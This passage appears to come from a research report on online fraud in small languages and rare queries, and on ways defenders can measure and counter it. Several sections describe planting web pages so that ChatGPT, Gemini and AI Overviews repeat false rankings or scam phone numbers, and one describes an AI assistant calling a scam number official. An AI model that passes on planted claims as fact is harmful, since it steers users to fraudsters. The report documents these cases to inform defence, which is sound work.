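A spammer with an AI model doesn't need to know which rare queries people will type, because publishing a page for every possible rare query is cheaper than finding out. The table leaves out web hosting and the work of getting a search engine to index the pages.

A scam can earn far more per visitor. If one visitor in a hundred calls a fake help desk and loses $300, each visitor is worth $3 on average instead of 2 cents. At ten visitors a month, the page would earn back even the $20 paid to a writer within three weeks, not counting the cost of answering the phone. So fake help-desk pages were already worth writing by hand. Cheap generation should make the most difference to pages that earn very little per visitor, and most of those are junk rather than fraud.

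The French news outlet Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as mostly AI-generated, according to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026), a post on a French research institute's blog. The count doesn't show how many of the sites deceive their readers, or whether languages smaller than French have the same problem.

### Data voids

*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) introduced the term "data void" to describe a search query for which "the available relevant data is limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". A bad page can rank easily for such a query because it has little good content to compete against.

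Golebiewski and boyd give the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a place in Texas with about 500 people. The first page of results on Google and Bing consisted mostly of pages that services such as AccuWeather generate automatically for every town in the country. Hardly anyone except, probably, the two researchers searched for the name on Bing in February 2018. They judged that someone could reach the first page with some new content and a little search optimisation. The first page matters most because fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone to the second.

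BBC reporter Germain (2026), in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, tested how a single web page could affect AI answers. Germain published a page on a personal website ranking the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists, with Germain in first place, citing a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's results were repeating the ranking. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that search interest in the topic was a flat line, so the page had almost no competition. The experiment shows how easily one page can shape AI answers on a topic with little other coverage, but not that it could displace the correct answer to a question that many good pages already cover.

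Commercial queries can be almost as easy to manipulate. According to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), marketers found in 2025 that a company could get AI Overviews to call it the best in its field by publishing an article that said so.

A rarely searched topic can also draw many searchers overnight. Few people had looked up Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, until a gunman attacked its church in November 2017. Within hours, people posting on Twitter and Reddit had pushed a false claim about the gunman's politics onto the first page of search results. The same could happen on a tiny scale when a private person dies and friends search for the name. A spammer who publishes a made-up obituary that day would have little competition, and AI makes it easy to write one for every death notice.

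Golebiewski and boyd were mainly concerned with propaganda. A data void is worth little to a fraudster unless the few people who search are about to spend money, as people looking for a company's phone number often are.

### From a search to a stolen payment

Swiggy, a large Indian delivery company, has no customer helpline, as its website states. A search for its phone number is a data void, even though Swiggy is famous, because there is no correct number to find. When someone asked Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-style version of search, it still listed several "customer service contact options", according to Tech Edition (2025). One number belonged to a service for Swiggy's business partners, and the other two were in no official directory.

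To steal from callers, a scammer with a phone line first needs people to find the number. Aurascape, a security company, reported in December 2025 that scammers were planting false airline numbers on hacked government and university sites, in blogs and YouTube descriptions, and in Yelp reviews. ZeroFox, another security company, describes scammers who wrote pages as questions, uploaded them as PDFs to .gov and .edu sites, and reposted them on forums such as Goodreads. They were taking advantage of the reputation of sites that search engines and language models tend to treat as reliable.

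An AI system then picks up the number from these pages. When Aurascape's researchers asked an AI assistant for the official Emirates reservations number, it gave them a scam call centre's number and called it official. It gave the same number when asked about booking a British Airways flight. Using one number for several airlines is cheap for the scammer, but it also makes it easy for investigators to link the pages.

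Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* reports that Alex Rivlin wanted to book a shuttle for a cruise and searched for "royal caribbean customer service phone number 24 hours usa". Royal Caribbean is a large cruise line, but few honest pages are likely to match that exact phrase. Scammers can write pages for hundreds of such variations, and AI makes this easier.

Once the customer calls, the scammer asks for money. The person who answered Rivlin's call asked for a credit card to pay for the shuttle, then for extra fees and more personal details, and Rivlin backed out (case retold in Gizmochina, 2025). An Indian customer who thought they were calling Swiggy's grocery service was told to share their screen and accept a "UPI request", which sends money immediately through India's instant payment system. Tech Edition reports that a 65-year-old man lost more than US$3,000 after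 searching Google for "Swiggy call centre", but not whether he got the number from an AI answer or an ordinary result.

Victim density, in Herley's formula, must be very high among these callers. Someone who dials a help desk already believes that it is real and has a problem to solve, whereas someone who answers an unexpected message may be curious or suspicious. A scammer can afford to pay a person to take such calls, and a few a day may be enough. The false number is therefore one of the few scams that can profit from rare queries without AI.

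AARP, the American organisation for older people, has heard from victims who looked up customer service for the insurer Geico, the cable company Spectrum and the bank Wells Fargo. One man searched for help with his hacked Facebook account and reached an impostor who charged him to fix it. AARP's podcast covered fake numbers in Google results in 2023, before AI Overviews launched.

An AI answer makes the deception harder to spot. A list of links shows that the number comes from a PDF on a university's website, which is an unlikely source for an airline's phone number. An AI answer that gives one number and presents it as official hides that clue from anyone who doesn't check the sources.

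### How often it happens

The evidence on how often AI answers contain scam numbers is anecdotal. The Rivlin case began as a Facebook post and the Swiggy grocery case as a Reddit post. *Wired*, as quoted on the links blog skybrian, wrote that it was unclear how the numbers got into the answers and that planted web pages were the best guess. Aurascape and ZeroFox have since supplied direct evidence of planting, but both sell security services and benefit if the problem looks serious.

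Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* is the only one of these reports that gives an error rate. Seer, a marketing agency, put 178 questions such as "What is Chase Bank's phone number?" to seven AI search tools. A wrong number might be out of date, belong to another department or be made up by the model, so it isn't necessarily a scam number. When someone at Seer asked six AI models for the agency's own contact details, four gave a number, and only one of those was right. The tools might do worse on less famous companies, but one agency is too small a sample to tell.

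### Machine-translated text before ChatGPT

Spammers can also reach new readers by translating a page. If each version costs almost nothing, an Estonian version that earns a few cents a year is worth having.

In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of machine translation in web pages that the archive Common Crawl had collected between December 2017 and February 2020, well before ChatGPT. They matched sentences that were translations of one another, which gave them 6.4 billion unique sentences in 90 languages, and counted how many languages each sentence appeared in. A sentence that appears in two languages may well have been translated by a person. One that appears in eight was probably translated by machine, because few people would pay for that many translations of an ordinary sentence.

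Translated sentences from the ten languages with the most text appeared in 4.0 languages on average, and those from the ten with the least appeared in 8.6. Translations also got worse as the number of languages rose, with an automatic quality score averaging 74.5 for sentences in two languages and 68.3 for those in eight or more. Thompson and colleagues concluded that machines had produced most of the widely translated text, and that this text made up a large part of all web text in the smaller languages.

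The researchers also had linguists sort 10,000 English sentences by topic. "Conversation and opinion" rose from 22.5% of the sentences that appeared in two languages to 40.1% of those in eight or more. When the researchers looked up 100 of these, most came from articles that took little skill to write, such as one giving six tips for new boat owners. They suspected that someone had produced the articles in English and then translated them in bulk, both to earn advertising revenue.

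The study supports the claim about quality better than the claim about motive. Some of the text probably came from honest websites that had installed a translation plug-in for foreign visitors. The makers of another collection of web text told Thompson and colleagues that simple rules for removing the output of such plug-ins filtered out most of their text in small languages. Common Crawl may also pick up too many translated pages, because it follows links and many pages link to their own translations. For the 36 smallest of the 90 languages, the researchers could not work out what share of all text had a translation.

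A lot of low-quality text had reached smaller languages before generative AI, and at least some of it was probably published to earn advertising money. It spread into languages where human translation would have been too expensive, but hardly any of it seems to be fraud. AI models now translate much better than the tools of 2020, so a newer count might find more machine translation and fewer obvious mistakes.

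### Small Wikipedias

Greenlandic has about 60,000 speakers, but in two decades only one or two Greenlandic contributors worked on its Wikipedia, and most articles were short or unintelligible. The committee that oversees Wikipedia's languages accepted a proposal to close it, for reasons recorded in Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*. Machine translation, first from experimental Greenlandic tools and later from products such as Google Translate, had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language. But the main failure was that the site never had enough people to notice and correct it.

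Larger Wikipedias also have trouble with AI translation, but they have editors who can act. *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, March 2026) quotes a 404 Media report that editors had restricted a group of contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI and had introduced errors.

None of this is fraud in the sense used here. The paid translators didn't trick readers out of anything, but they damaged the reference material that people use to check claims. According to LaLIST, Wikipedia has found more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of the French news sites on Next's list. Some of those references may date from before the sites turned to AI, since spammers buy the addresses of defunct websites. A fraudster who wants an invented investment firm to look established could get an article about it onto one of these sites, and a careless Wikipedia editor might cite it.

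The damage may also reach fraud detection. Thompson and colleagues warn that models trained on machine-translated text could write less fluently and make more things up. Developers also tend to include Wikipedia several times in training data because they regard it as high quality, which gives its errors extra weight. A moderation model for Greenlandic could therefore learn from sentences that no Greenlander would write. But none of these works measured the effect on catching scams, and the Japanese phishing experiment suggests that a lack of labelled scams matters more than bad text in general.

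### Google's rules and how it enforces them

In March 2024, Google extended its rule against automatically generated content into a ban on scaled content abuse that also covers pages written by people (Google, 2024), so the company doesn't have to prove that AI wrote something. The examples now include copying other sites' content and translating it without adding much value. A rule against doorway pages covers near-identical pages aimed at different towns that all send visitors to the same place. Another bans fake contact details for real businesses, such as the false airline numbers.

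In May 2026 Google clarified that all its spam rules also apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode. PPC Land notes that Google has often taken months or years to build software that can enforce a new rule. Google can check page counts, publishing pace and template reuse without understanding the text, so its enforcement might vary less between languages than social media moderation does.

Google's public records can't confirm that. Its status dashboard lists four spam updates in 2026, in March, June, August and September. Google's *August 2026 spam update* (2026) notice says the update was global and covered all languages, and Google said the same about the March and June updates. But an update can run in every language and still catch far less spam in some of them. Google gave no breakdown by language, and it wouldn't tell Search Engine Roundtable what share of queries the June update had affected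 (*Google June 2026 Spam Update Has Finished Rolling Out*, 2026). To compare languages, someone would have to take matched samples of common and rare queries in, say, German and Slovene, and have native speakers rate the results.

Google does enforce one rule differently by region. The rule bars sites with a good reputation from hosting outside content mainly to help that content rank, such as a university hosting reviews of payday loans. Outside the European Economic Area, Google's reviewers can penalise the pages. For searches inside the area, which includes Slovenia, Google may rank that part of the site separately but doesn't apply the penalty. The European Commission opened an investigation into this policy in November 2025.

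When Google does act, it can demote a whole site. The search consultancy GSQi (2026) describes a site with 1.5 million pages in Google's index, about 85% of them in a section generated from templates. The whole site fell in the rankings during the August update, including the parts where real users had posted. GSQi attributes the drop to scaled content abuse, but this is one consultant's diagnosis of one site, and Google had still let the templated pages into its index in the first place.

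The gaps between the 2026 spam updates ranged from 37 to 92 days. A page that costs a spammer one cent and earns 20 cents a month makes between 25 and 61 cents in that time. Google's automated systems and human reviewers also work between updates, but they would have to remove such a page within a day or two of its first visitors to make it unprofitable.

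## Measuring fraud that nobody reports

Most figures about online fraud count what users reported or companies removed. Neither count can show whether fraud has moved into a niche, because both tend to fall when people stop looking for it.

Suppose that scammers post 1,000 listings a month in a small language and moderators find half of them, so the platform removes 500. The platform then moves most of these moderators to other work. Scammers notice and post 2,000 listings a month, of which the remaining moderators find 10%, so removals fall to 200. Fraud has doubled, and the number of scams left online has risen from 500 to 1,800, but someone who saw only the removals would conclude that fraud had dropped by 60%.

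Falling reports can also mislead, since users may have given up reporting. Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) cited a drop in user reports and the removal of over 134 million scam ads so far that year. A company can present falling reports as less fraud and rising removals as better enforcement, so most combinations of the two measures can look like progress.

Meta later said it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported the ads. That percentage leaves out scams that nobody found, and it rises when people stop reporting. If software removes 92 ads and user reports lead to the removal of another 8, the rate is 92%. If the reports stop, the rate becomes 100%, and those 8 ads stay up.

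The number of removals also depends on who reports the fraud. Debunk.org, a Lithuanian organisation, is a "trusted flagger" under the EU's Digital Services Act, so platforms must give its reports priority. Its reports led Meta to take down 26,255 Facebook pages and an estimated 5.9 million ads in 2025, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026). A country with just as much fraud but no such organisation would probably have far fewer removals.

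### Checking posts at random

The most direct way to measure fraud is to pick posts at random, including posts that nobody has flagged, and check them. If a share p of all posts are scams, the chance that a random sample of n posts contains none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If a sample contains no scams, we can be 95% confident that prevalence is below the rate at which a sample of that size would contain at least one scam 95% of the time.

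| Posts checked, none of them scams | Prevalence is probably below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Suppose a platform checks 10,000 posts, divided among languages in proportion to traffic. A language with 0.1% of the traffic gets ten checks. If all ten posts are clean, a dashboard would show 0% fraud, although one post in five in that language could be a scam. Each niche therefore needs a minimum sample. Its size depends on the lowest fraud rate the platform wants to detect and hardly at all on the size of the niche, so the platform needs to check about as many posts in Slovene as in German.

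This doesn't take much work. A sample of 3,000 posts in each of the EU's 24 official languages comes to 72,000 posts. At the moderators' usual pace of about 35 seconds a post, reviewing them would take 700 hours, or 29 hours per language.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampling system that Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has run every day for over a year. The company defines prevalence as the share of views, not posts, that went to content breaking a given rule, because a post that nobody sees does no harm. Each day the system samples from everything people viewed, and an AI model labels each item in the sample. For three areas of policy, the typical sample is between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day. The results correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, so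 reports alone would give Pinterest a different picture.

Every breakdown, including by the viewer's country, uses the same global sample. This is efficient, but it can leave a small country with ten items. Dobi and colleagues suggest pooling several days of data when violations are rare. At ten items a day, a small country would take a month to reach 300, and a scam that ran for a week would be over by then.

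Most posts are harmless, so Pinterest samples risky-looking ones more often, then corrects for this. For example, software might mark 1,000 of 100,000 listings as risky. Reviewers check 500 of the risky listings and find 50 scams, then check 500 of the other 99,000 and find one. The raw rate is 51 in 1,000, or 5.1%, but risky listings are overrepresented in the sample. Each risky listing checked represents two listings, and each of the others checked represents 198. The corrected estimate is 50 × 2 + 1 × 198 = 298 scams, or about 0.3% of all listings.

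The single scam among the ordinary-looking listings accounts for two-thirds of that estimate. If reviewers had happened to miss it, the estimate would have been 0.1%. Dobi and colleagues found in a simulation that moderate weighting towards risky items narrowed the margin of error by about 46%, while extreme weighting made it much wider. When they made the risk scores less accurate, as they might be in a language the software reads badly, the estimates stayed correct on average, but the margin of error grew by up to 63%. A weak classifier in Slovene therefore wouldn't bias this kind of estimate, but reviewers would need a bigger sample.

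### Correcting an imperfect labeller

AI makes it affordable to label large samples, and Pinterest estimates that it cuts the cost per label by about 95%. But the AI model makes mistakes, and when fraud is rare, even a few wrongly flagged cases can outnumber the real ones.

Two numbers describe a labeller. Sensitivity is another name for recall, the share of scams that it flags, and specificity is the share of honest posts that it leaves alone. The flagged rate combines correct flags with false ones:

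flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Rearranging this gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. The table applies it to a labeller that flags 5% of posts and catches 80% of scams.

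| Specificity | True rate of fraud |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0% |
| 97% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 5.1% |

A labeller that wrongly flags one honest post in 20 will flag 5% of posts even when there is no fraud. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest posts in English and 5% in Slovene, it could flag 5% of all posts in each language although all the fraud is in English. A platform that measured the labeller's error rate only in English would then wrongly report equal fraud in both languages. Native speakers therefore have to check the labeller separately in each language.

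They can measure specificity fairly quickly, because nearly all posts are honest. If they check 300 honest posts and the AI has flagged none, its false-positive rate is probably below 1%. Dobi and colleagues point out that this may not be good enough. When true prevalence is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means that about half of all flags are wrong. In a sample of a few hundred posts, the simplest remedy is for a Slovene speaker to check every flagged post, since flagging 5% of 300 posts would leave only 15 to check.

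Sensitivity is harder to measure, because a random sample may contain hardly any scams to test the labeller on. A bank or the police could supply known examples, but somebody has already recognised those scams, so the labeller may do better on them than on new ones. Low sensitivity also weakens the evidence from a sample with no flags. If the labeller catches only one scam in five, finding no flags in 300 posts rules out only scam rates above about 5%, instead of the 1% for a labeller that catches every scam.

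If we don't know a detector's sensitivity, finding no fraud doesn't put an upper limit on how much there is. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI models that judge the work of AI agents, includes a case where the judge flagged nothing. It concludes that a 0% rate from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate unless people check some of the cases independently.

According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction also breaks down when a labeller is barely better than chance, because the denominator is then close to zero. For example, if a labeller with 30% sensitivity and 75% specificity flags 26% of posts, the estimated true rate is 20%. At 76% specificity, the estimate would be 33%. No realistic number of checks could measure specificity precisely enough to make that labeller useful.

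Human labels can shift as well. In late 2025 the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributed to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. A platform that improved its Slovene reviewers might also see measured fraud in Slovene jump, so it should have those reviewers relabel some old posts before concluding that fraud has risen.

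### Mixing random checks with targeted ones

A random check usually finds nothing, so a fraud team has good reason to spend its time on the most suspicious cases. But if it checks only those, it learns nothing about the places that its software rates as safe. The software may rate Slovene messages as safe because nobody has ever labelled a Slovene scam.

Tax authorities have the same problem. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits people it suspects of underpaying, and also audits about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year to estimate total unpaid tax. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tests whether one set of audits could both find underpayment and estimate its total.

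The researchers used random audits from 2006 to 2014, for which the IRS had already established what each person owed. They treated these returns as the whole population and had each method choose 600 a year to "audit". The methods chose at random for the first two years, then could learn from earlier results, which arrived a year late. Each method also had to estimate the average underpayment across all returns, including those it hadn't chosen. The researchers repeated the exercise on 20 different subsets of the data.

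The "greedy" method always picked the returns with the highest predicted underpayment. A second method chose about a tenth of its audits at random and the rest the same way as the greedy method. A third, adaptive bin sampling, sorted returns into bands by predicted underpayment. It then drew a band at random, with riskier bands more likely to come up, and picked a return at random from that band. Because the researchers knew each return's chance of being chosen, they could reweight the results, much as Pinterest does.

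| Method | Unpaid tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimates | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Greedy, with some random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Adding randomness to audit selection reduced the money found by about 5%, though that difference may be due to chance. Purely random audits reduced it by more than two-thirds. So a fraud team can probably learn a lot about what it is missing without catching much less fraud.

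The best mixture is less clear. The 0.4% error is an average over many runs, in which overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Any single estimate from adaptive bin sampling could easily be 30% too high or too low, so the greedy method with a few random audits would usually have been closer to the truth. Henderson and colleagues still prefer adaptive bin sampling because it is unbiased, as US government agencies may need their official estimates to be. A platform that wants to know whether fraud in one language is five times as common as in another could tolerate either kind of error.

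The greedy method probably did better here than it would for a fraud team, because it started with two years of random audits and US tax returns have a lot in common. A fraud model with no Slovene scams in its training data has nothing comparable to start from. The 10% of checks set aside for random sampling also has to include enough posts from each niche, or most of those checks will go to the largest markets.

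### Comparing two lists

Outsiders who can't sample a platform's posts may be able to estimate how many scams there are by comparing two incomplete lists. Biologists developed this method, capture-recapture, to count wild animals.

Suppose that a bank has identified 60 accounts that received money from marketplace scams, and a consumer group has independently identified 50. Fifteen accounts are on both lists. The bank has therefore found 15 of the consumer group's 50, or 30%. If it has found 30% of all such accounts, there are 60 / 0.3 = 200. In general,

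total = (size of the first list × size of the second) / number on both.

The two lists together contain 95 different accounts, so about 105 are on neither.

This works only if being on one list doesn't make an account more or less likely to be on the other. If the consumer group sends its findings to the bank, the overlap might be 30, and the estimate drops to 100. If the two lists cover different kinds of scam, the overlap might be only 5, and the estimate rises to 600. With only two lists, nobody can test whether they are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, which reviews using the method to count illnesses, recommends using at least three lists.

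Lists of online scams often draw on the same reports. *ReDence* (2026), a tool that detects scam websites, reported 4,042 sites to four services that protect web users, including Google Safe Browsing and Microsoft's SmartScreen. Within a week, all four covered substantially more of these sites. Anyone who then compared two of the services would find a large overlap, partly because both had received the same reports. They would conclude that few scams were missing, even if many were.

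A bigger problem is that some scams are hard for everyone to find. In 1998 researchers estimated the size of the web from the overlap between six search engines, and warned that their figure was too low because the engines tended to find the same pages. A 2004 reanalysis that allowed for this gave about 2.5 times as many pages, according to *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026). Blocklists probably all tend to miss job scams, whose websites contain no malicious code. Of 135 such sites that the detection system in *Anansi* (2026) found, VirusTotal, which combines many security tools, detected 29.6% and Google Safe Browsing detected 15.6%.

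In a niche with little moderation and few complaints, many scams may have almost no chance of appearing on any list, so a capture-recapture estimate is closer to a minimum than to a full count. The lists are also likely to be short, so a single match can change the estimate a lot. With lists of six and five scams, one shared entry gives an estimate of 30 and two give 15.

The answer also depends on what counts as one scam. *Fishing for phishes* (2007) applied the method to two lists of phishing sites over 80 days, after grouping sites that behaved alike. The lists covered about 40% of the scams but 80% of the blocks of neighbouring internet addresses that the phishers used. Because AI can now word every listing differently, investigators may do better to count bank accounts than listings.

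### Test purchases, test ads and decoy victims

All the methods so far work only if a person can recognise a scam by looking at it. That isn't possible with the free-sofa listing, so somebody has to test it by trying to get the sofa.

A regulator could pick listings at random, try to buy the items and record what arrives. Sixty purchases at $20 each would cost $1,200, and if all 60 items arrived, the fraud rate would probably be below 5%. For free items, the tester could ask to collect in person before paying anything. A scammer would always have to refuse, though an honest seller might too. Choosing only suspicious listings would help catch fraudsters but would do little to show how common they are.

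Testers can also measure the detection rate by posting fakes themselves, as Horwitz did with an ad promising 10% a week. In *PhishTime*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2020) looked for phishing sites that were still getting past blocklists, copied their important features in a controlled setting and measured how the blocklists responded. Similar tests could compare detection rates across languages. If a platform removes 40% of test listings in German and 20% of identical ones in Slovene, then removing 40 real scams in each language would suggest a total of 100 in German and 200 in Slovene. This assumes that the platform catches the fakes about as often as the real ones, which depends on how well testers imitate the scammers' accounts as well as their text. Testers must also avoid misleading real customers.

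Defenders can use decoys to pose as possible victims. The simplest decoy is a set of unused phone numbers or email addresses in each country. If 1,000 Slovene numbers receive 50 scam messages a month and 1,000 Austrian numbers receive 100, we can compare the two countries without relying on anyone to complain. Japan's anti-phishing council already uses a test address to see where phishing mail comes from.

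AI agents can also reply to the scammer and keep talking until the scammer reveals a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet. This is especially useful for measuring unreported fraud, because the bank can then look up who else has paid into that account. Satyam and colleagues cite a real deployment with more than 2,600 such conversations. They also modeled what happens when scammers learn to expect decoys.

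In the model, a scammer doesn't know whether the other person is a victim or a decoy. Each reply makes the scammer a little more or less suspicious. The scammer can give up at any point, losing the time already spent, or continue and reveal the account details. When 30% of the people a scammer talks to are decoys, the decoys obtain account details in 22.9% of their conversations.

Adding decoys produces more information only up to a point. When decoys make up 5% of contacts, scammers abandon fewer than 1% of conversations. At 80%, they abandon 77.6%, and only 3.5% of decoys yield any information. The total number of accounts revealed peaks when decoys are about 45% of contacts. Scammers start to lose money when the share is between 55% and 60%.

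Scammers can also get better at spotting decoys. If decoys don't improve, their success rate falls from 22.9% to 2.4% as scammers' ability to spot them rises from the model's baseline to the maximum. If decoys also become more lifelike, the rate rises instead, to 36.7% in one case. Satyam and colleagues stress that these thresholds depend on the values they chose and aren't forecasts.

The loss threshold looks especially doubtful for automated scams. In the baseline, each turn with a decoy costs the scammer 5% of what a successful scam brings in. For a $70 delivery fee, that is $3.50 a turn, but an AI model can handle a whole conversation for about 1.5 cents. At that cost, a scammer could tolerate far more decoys. But cheaper conversations also make scammers less careful. When Satyam and colleagues cut the baseline cost to a quarter, scammers no longer abandoned any conversations, and the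 share of decoys that got account details rose from 21.8% to 36.8%.

If decoys uncover fewer accounts, there may be less fraud, or scammers may have become more cautious. User reports have the same ambiguity. First messages are a better measure of how much fraud reaches a country, because scammers send them before any conversation that could make them suspicious.

### What platforms publish

Platforms measure and publish the prevalence of some kinds of harmful content. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts nudity at 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026 and violent content at 0.20–0.21%. Its key findings include no such figure for scams and don't break prevalence down by language. The company's internal estimates of daily scam ads and unpaid scam attempts suggest it could publish at least a rough worldwide figure. In March it promised more comprehensive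 data on scams. Pinterest keeps its prevalence levels for sensitive policies confidential.

EU law doesn't fill the gap. Its common template for transparency reports covers notices from users, removals, appeals, automated moderation and staff, but has no file for prevalence, as the list of files in Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026) shows. The largest platforms have to break down their automated actions by language, according to Checkstep, a company that sells moderation software. Defenders can use these counts to spot a language with no enforcement, but not to tell whether a language has little fraud or the platform finds little of it.

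Tech Policy Press published a proposal for comparing languages in other ways, such as by how often users' appeals against removals succeed. The proposal includes the caveat that equal success rates could hide a problem if speakers of one language don't know they can appeal. Its comparisons focus on how well moderation works, so a platform could score equally in two languages and still have ten times as much fraud in one.

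### How Meta cleaned up the searches that regulators used

Regulators without their own data may use whatever a platform lets them search. In Japan, as described earlier, regulators judged Meta by looking for scams in its public Ad Library. Meta's staff found out which searches the regulators used and deleted the scams that came up.

In internal documents, Meta described this as managing the "prevalence perception" of scam ads, according to the Reuters story that Carrier Management reprinted. It aimed to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". A prominent legislator told a Japanese news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification rules that Meta feared.

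Meta then built lists of likely search terms for other countries and used the tactic in markets including the United States, India, Brazil and Thailand. It also changed the library so that searches showed only active ads by default, which hid the scams it had already removed. Meta ran its enforcement checks again on any ad that came up in a new search.

Meta's spokesman said that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platform. That is true of the ads Meta deleted, but the searches may have covered only a small part of the total. If a platform has 10,000 scam ads and regulators' searches find 500, deleting those 500 cuts the real number by 5% and the number regulators can see by 100%. The second check on every ad that appears in a search makes this worse, because searching itself removes some of the evidence.

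Platforms could especially easily remove scams from only the results a regulator checks in a small language, since a regulator with two or three staff is likely to repeat a short list of searches. The regulator could guard against this by adding secret new search terms each month. If the old terms find no scams while the new ones find plenty, the platform has probably been cleaning up the results for the old terms. A better safeguard would be a legal right to draw random samples from everything users saw, including ads the platform has since removed. The platform couldn't then know in advance which ads the regulator would check, so it could only improve its results by showing people fewer scams.

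## How defenders can allocate attention and close gaps

Random samples and test purchases can show how much fraud each market has. A platform still has to divide its reviewers among those markets, and each extra hour of review in a market catches less fraud than the one before, because reviewers find the easy cases first.

### Dividing 100 hours of review

Suppose that h hours of review a month prevent a share h/(h + 25) of the harm that fraud would otherwise do in a market. The first 25 hours prevent half of the harm, and the next 50 prevent only another quarter. A platform has 100 hours for two markets, where fraud would cause $900,000 and $100,000 of harm. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

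The split is best when moving an hour from one market to the other would prevent no more harm. An extra hour in a market that already gets h hours prevents about harm × 25/(h + 25)², so h + 25 should be proportional to the square root of the market's harm. That gives 87.5 hours to the large market and 12.5 to the niche, and prevents about $733,000 of harm.

Now suppose fraud shifts until the potential harm is $500,000 in each market. If the hours stay where they were, the platform prevents about $556,000. Splitting the hours evenly would prevent $667,000, so noticing the shift is worth $111,000 a month.

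The platform could spend 10 of its 100 hours on random checks to detect such moves. Even if those checks stop no fraud, they cost $19,000 in a month when nothing has moved and gain $87,000 in a month when fraud has moved. A platform that misses a move also keeps losing money until it finds out.

Under this formula, small niches can get no hours even when their combined harm is large. With all 100 hours in the $900,000 market, one more hour there would still prevent about $1,440 of harm. The first hour in a niche prevents about 4% of the niche's harm, so a niche with less than $36,000 of harm gets no hours. A hundred niches with $10,000 of harm each would together have more harm than the large market, but the best plan would give them no hours.

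That changes if one check can cover all hundred niches, perhaps because their scams use the same few bank accounts. Defenders can then treat the niches as a single $1 million market that should get 52 of the 100 hours, and the total harm prevented rises from $720,000 to about $1.27 million.

### Checks that scammers can't predict

Many platforms have no random samples and might instead send reviewers wherever users reported the most fraud last month. Scammers can exploit this without knowing the rule, since they can see where their accounts last longest. Suppose they swap markets every month, so that the $900,000 of harm is always in the market that had little fraud the month before. The platform is then always a month behind and prevents $378,000 of harm, while splitting reviewers evenly between the markets would prevent $667,000.

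Researchers model this kind of problem as a security game, in which a defender usually commits to a strategy and an attacker observes it before choosing a target. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) describes uses of this model at airports and ports, including a system that the US Transportation Security Administration was testing for possible use at more than 400 airports.

Defenders often do best by choosing at random what to watch. Suppose one reviewer can watch either a large market or a niche each day. A scammer earns $300 a day in the large market or $200 in the niche, but nothing where the reviewer is watching. If the reviewer always watches the large market, the scammer works in the niche and makes $200 a day. If the reviewer instead chooses at random each day, with a 60% chance of watching the large market, the scammer can expect to make an average of $120 a day in either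 place.

Randomising fails if the scammer can find out which market the reviewer is checking each day. The scammer would then always work in the other market and average $240 a day, more than if the reviewer had never moved. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) makes the general point that randomising helps only when the attacker knows the odds but not the current choice. On a social platform, a scammer could post a few throwaway listings in each language every morning and see which ones survive. The platform would need to change its choice of language faster than scammers can test it.

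The odds can be public. *Audit Games* (2013), which models a hospital checking whether its employees have misused patients' records, argues that an audit system should still work when everybody knows the rules. Some defenders announce their odds to steer attackers towards a particular choice, according to work cited in *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025). For example, a platform whose classifiers work best in English could try to steer scammers towards English.

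Defenders can allocate attention well without finding the best possible plan. *When Simple is Near Optimal in Security Games* (Jalota, Ostrovsky and Pavone, 2024) studies an authority that divides inspectors among several locations and fines the people they catch cheating. Computing the best plan is very hard, but simple rules that put inspectors where they add the most achieve at least half of the best result. With one extra inspector, these rules do at least as well as the best plan without that inspector. In a case study of parking at Stanford University, the simple rules would have raised permit earnings by over $300,000 a year, or 2%.

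Unlike the cheats in that model, scammers can move to another location, and fines do little to deter those whom the authorities can't identify. The model is still a good argument for simple rules and for adding a Slovene reviewer, but it doesn't address displacement.

### Verifying every advertiser

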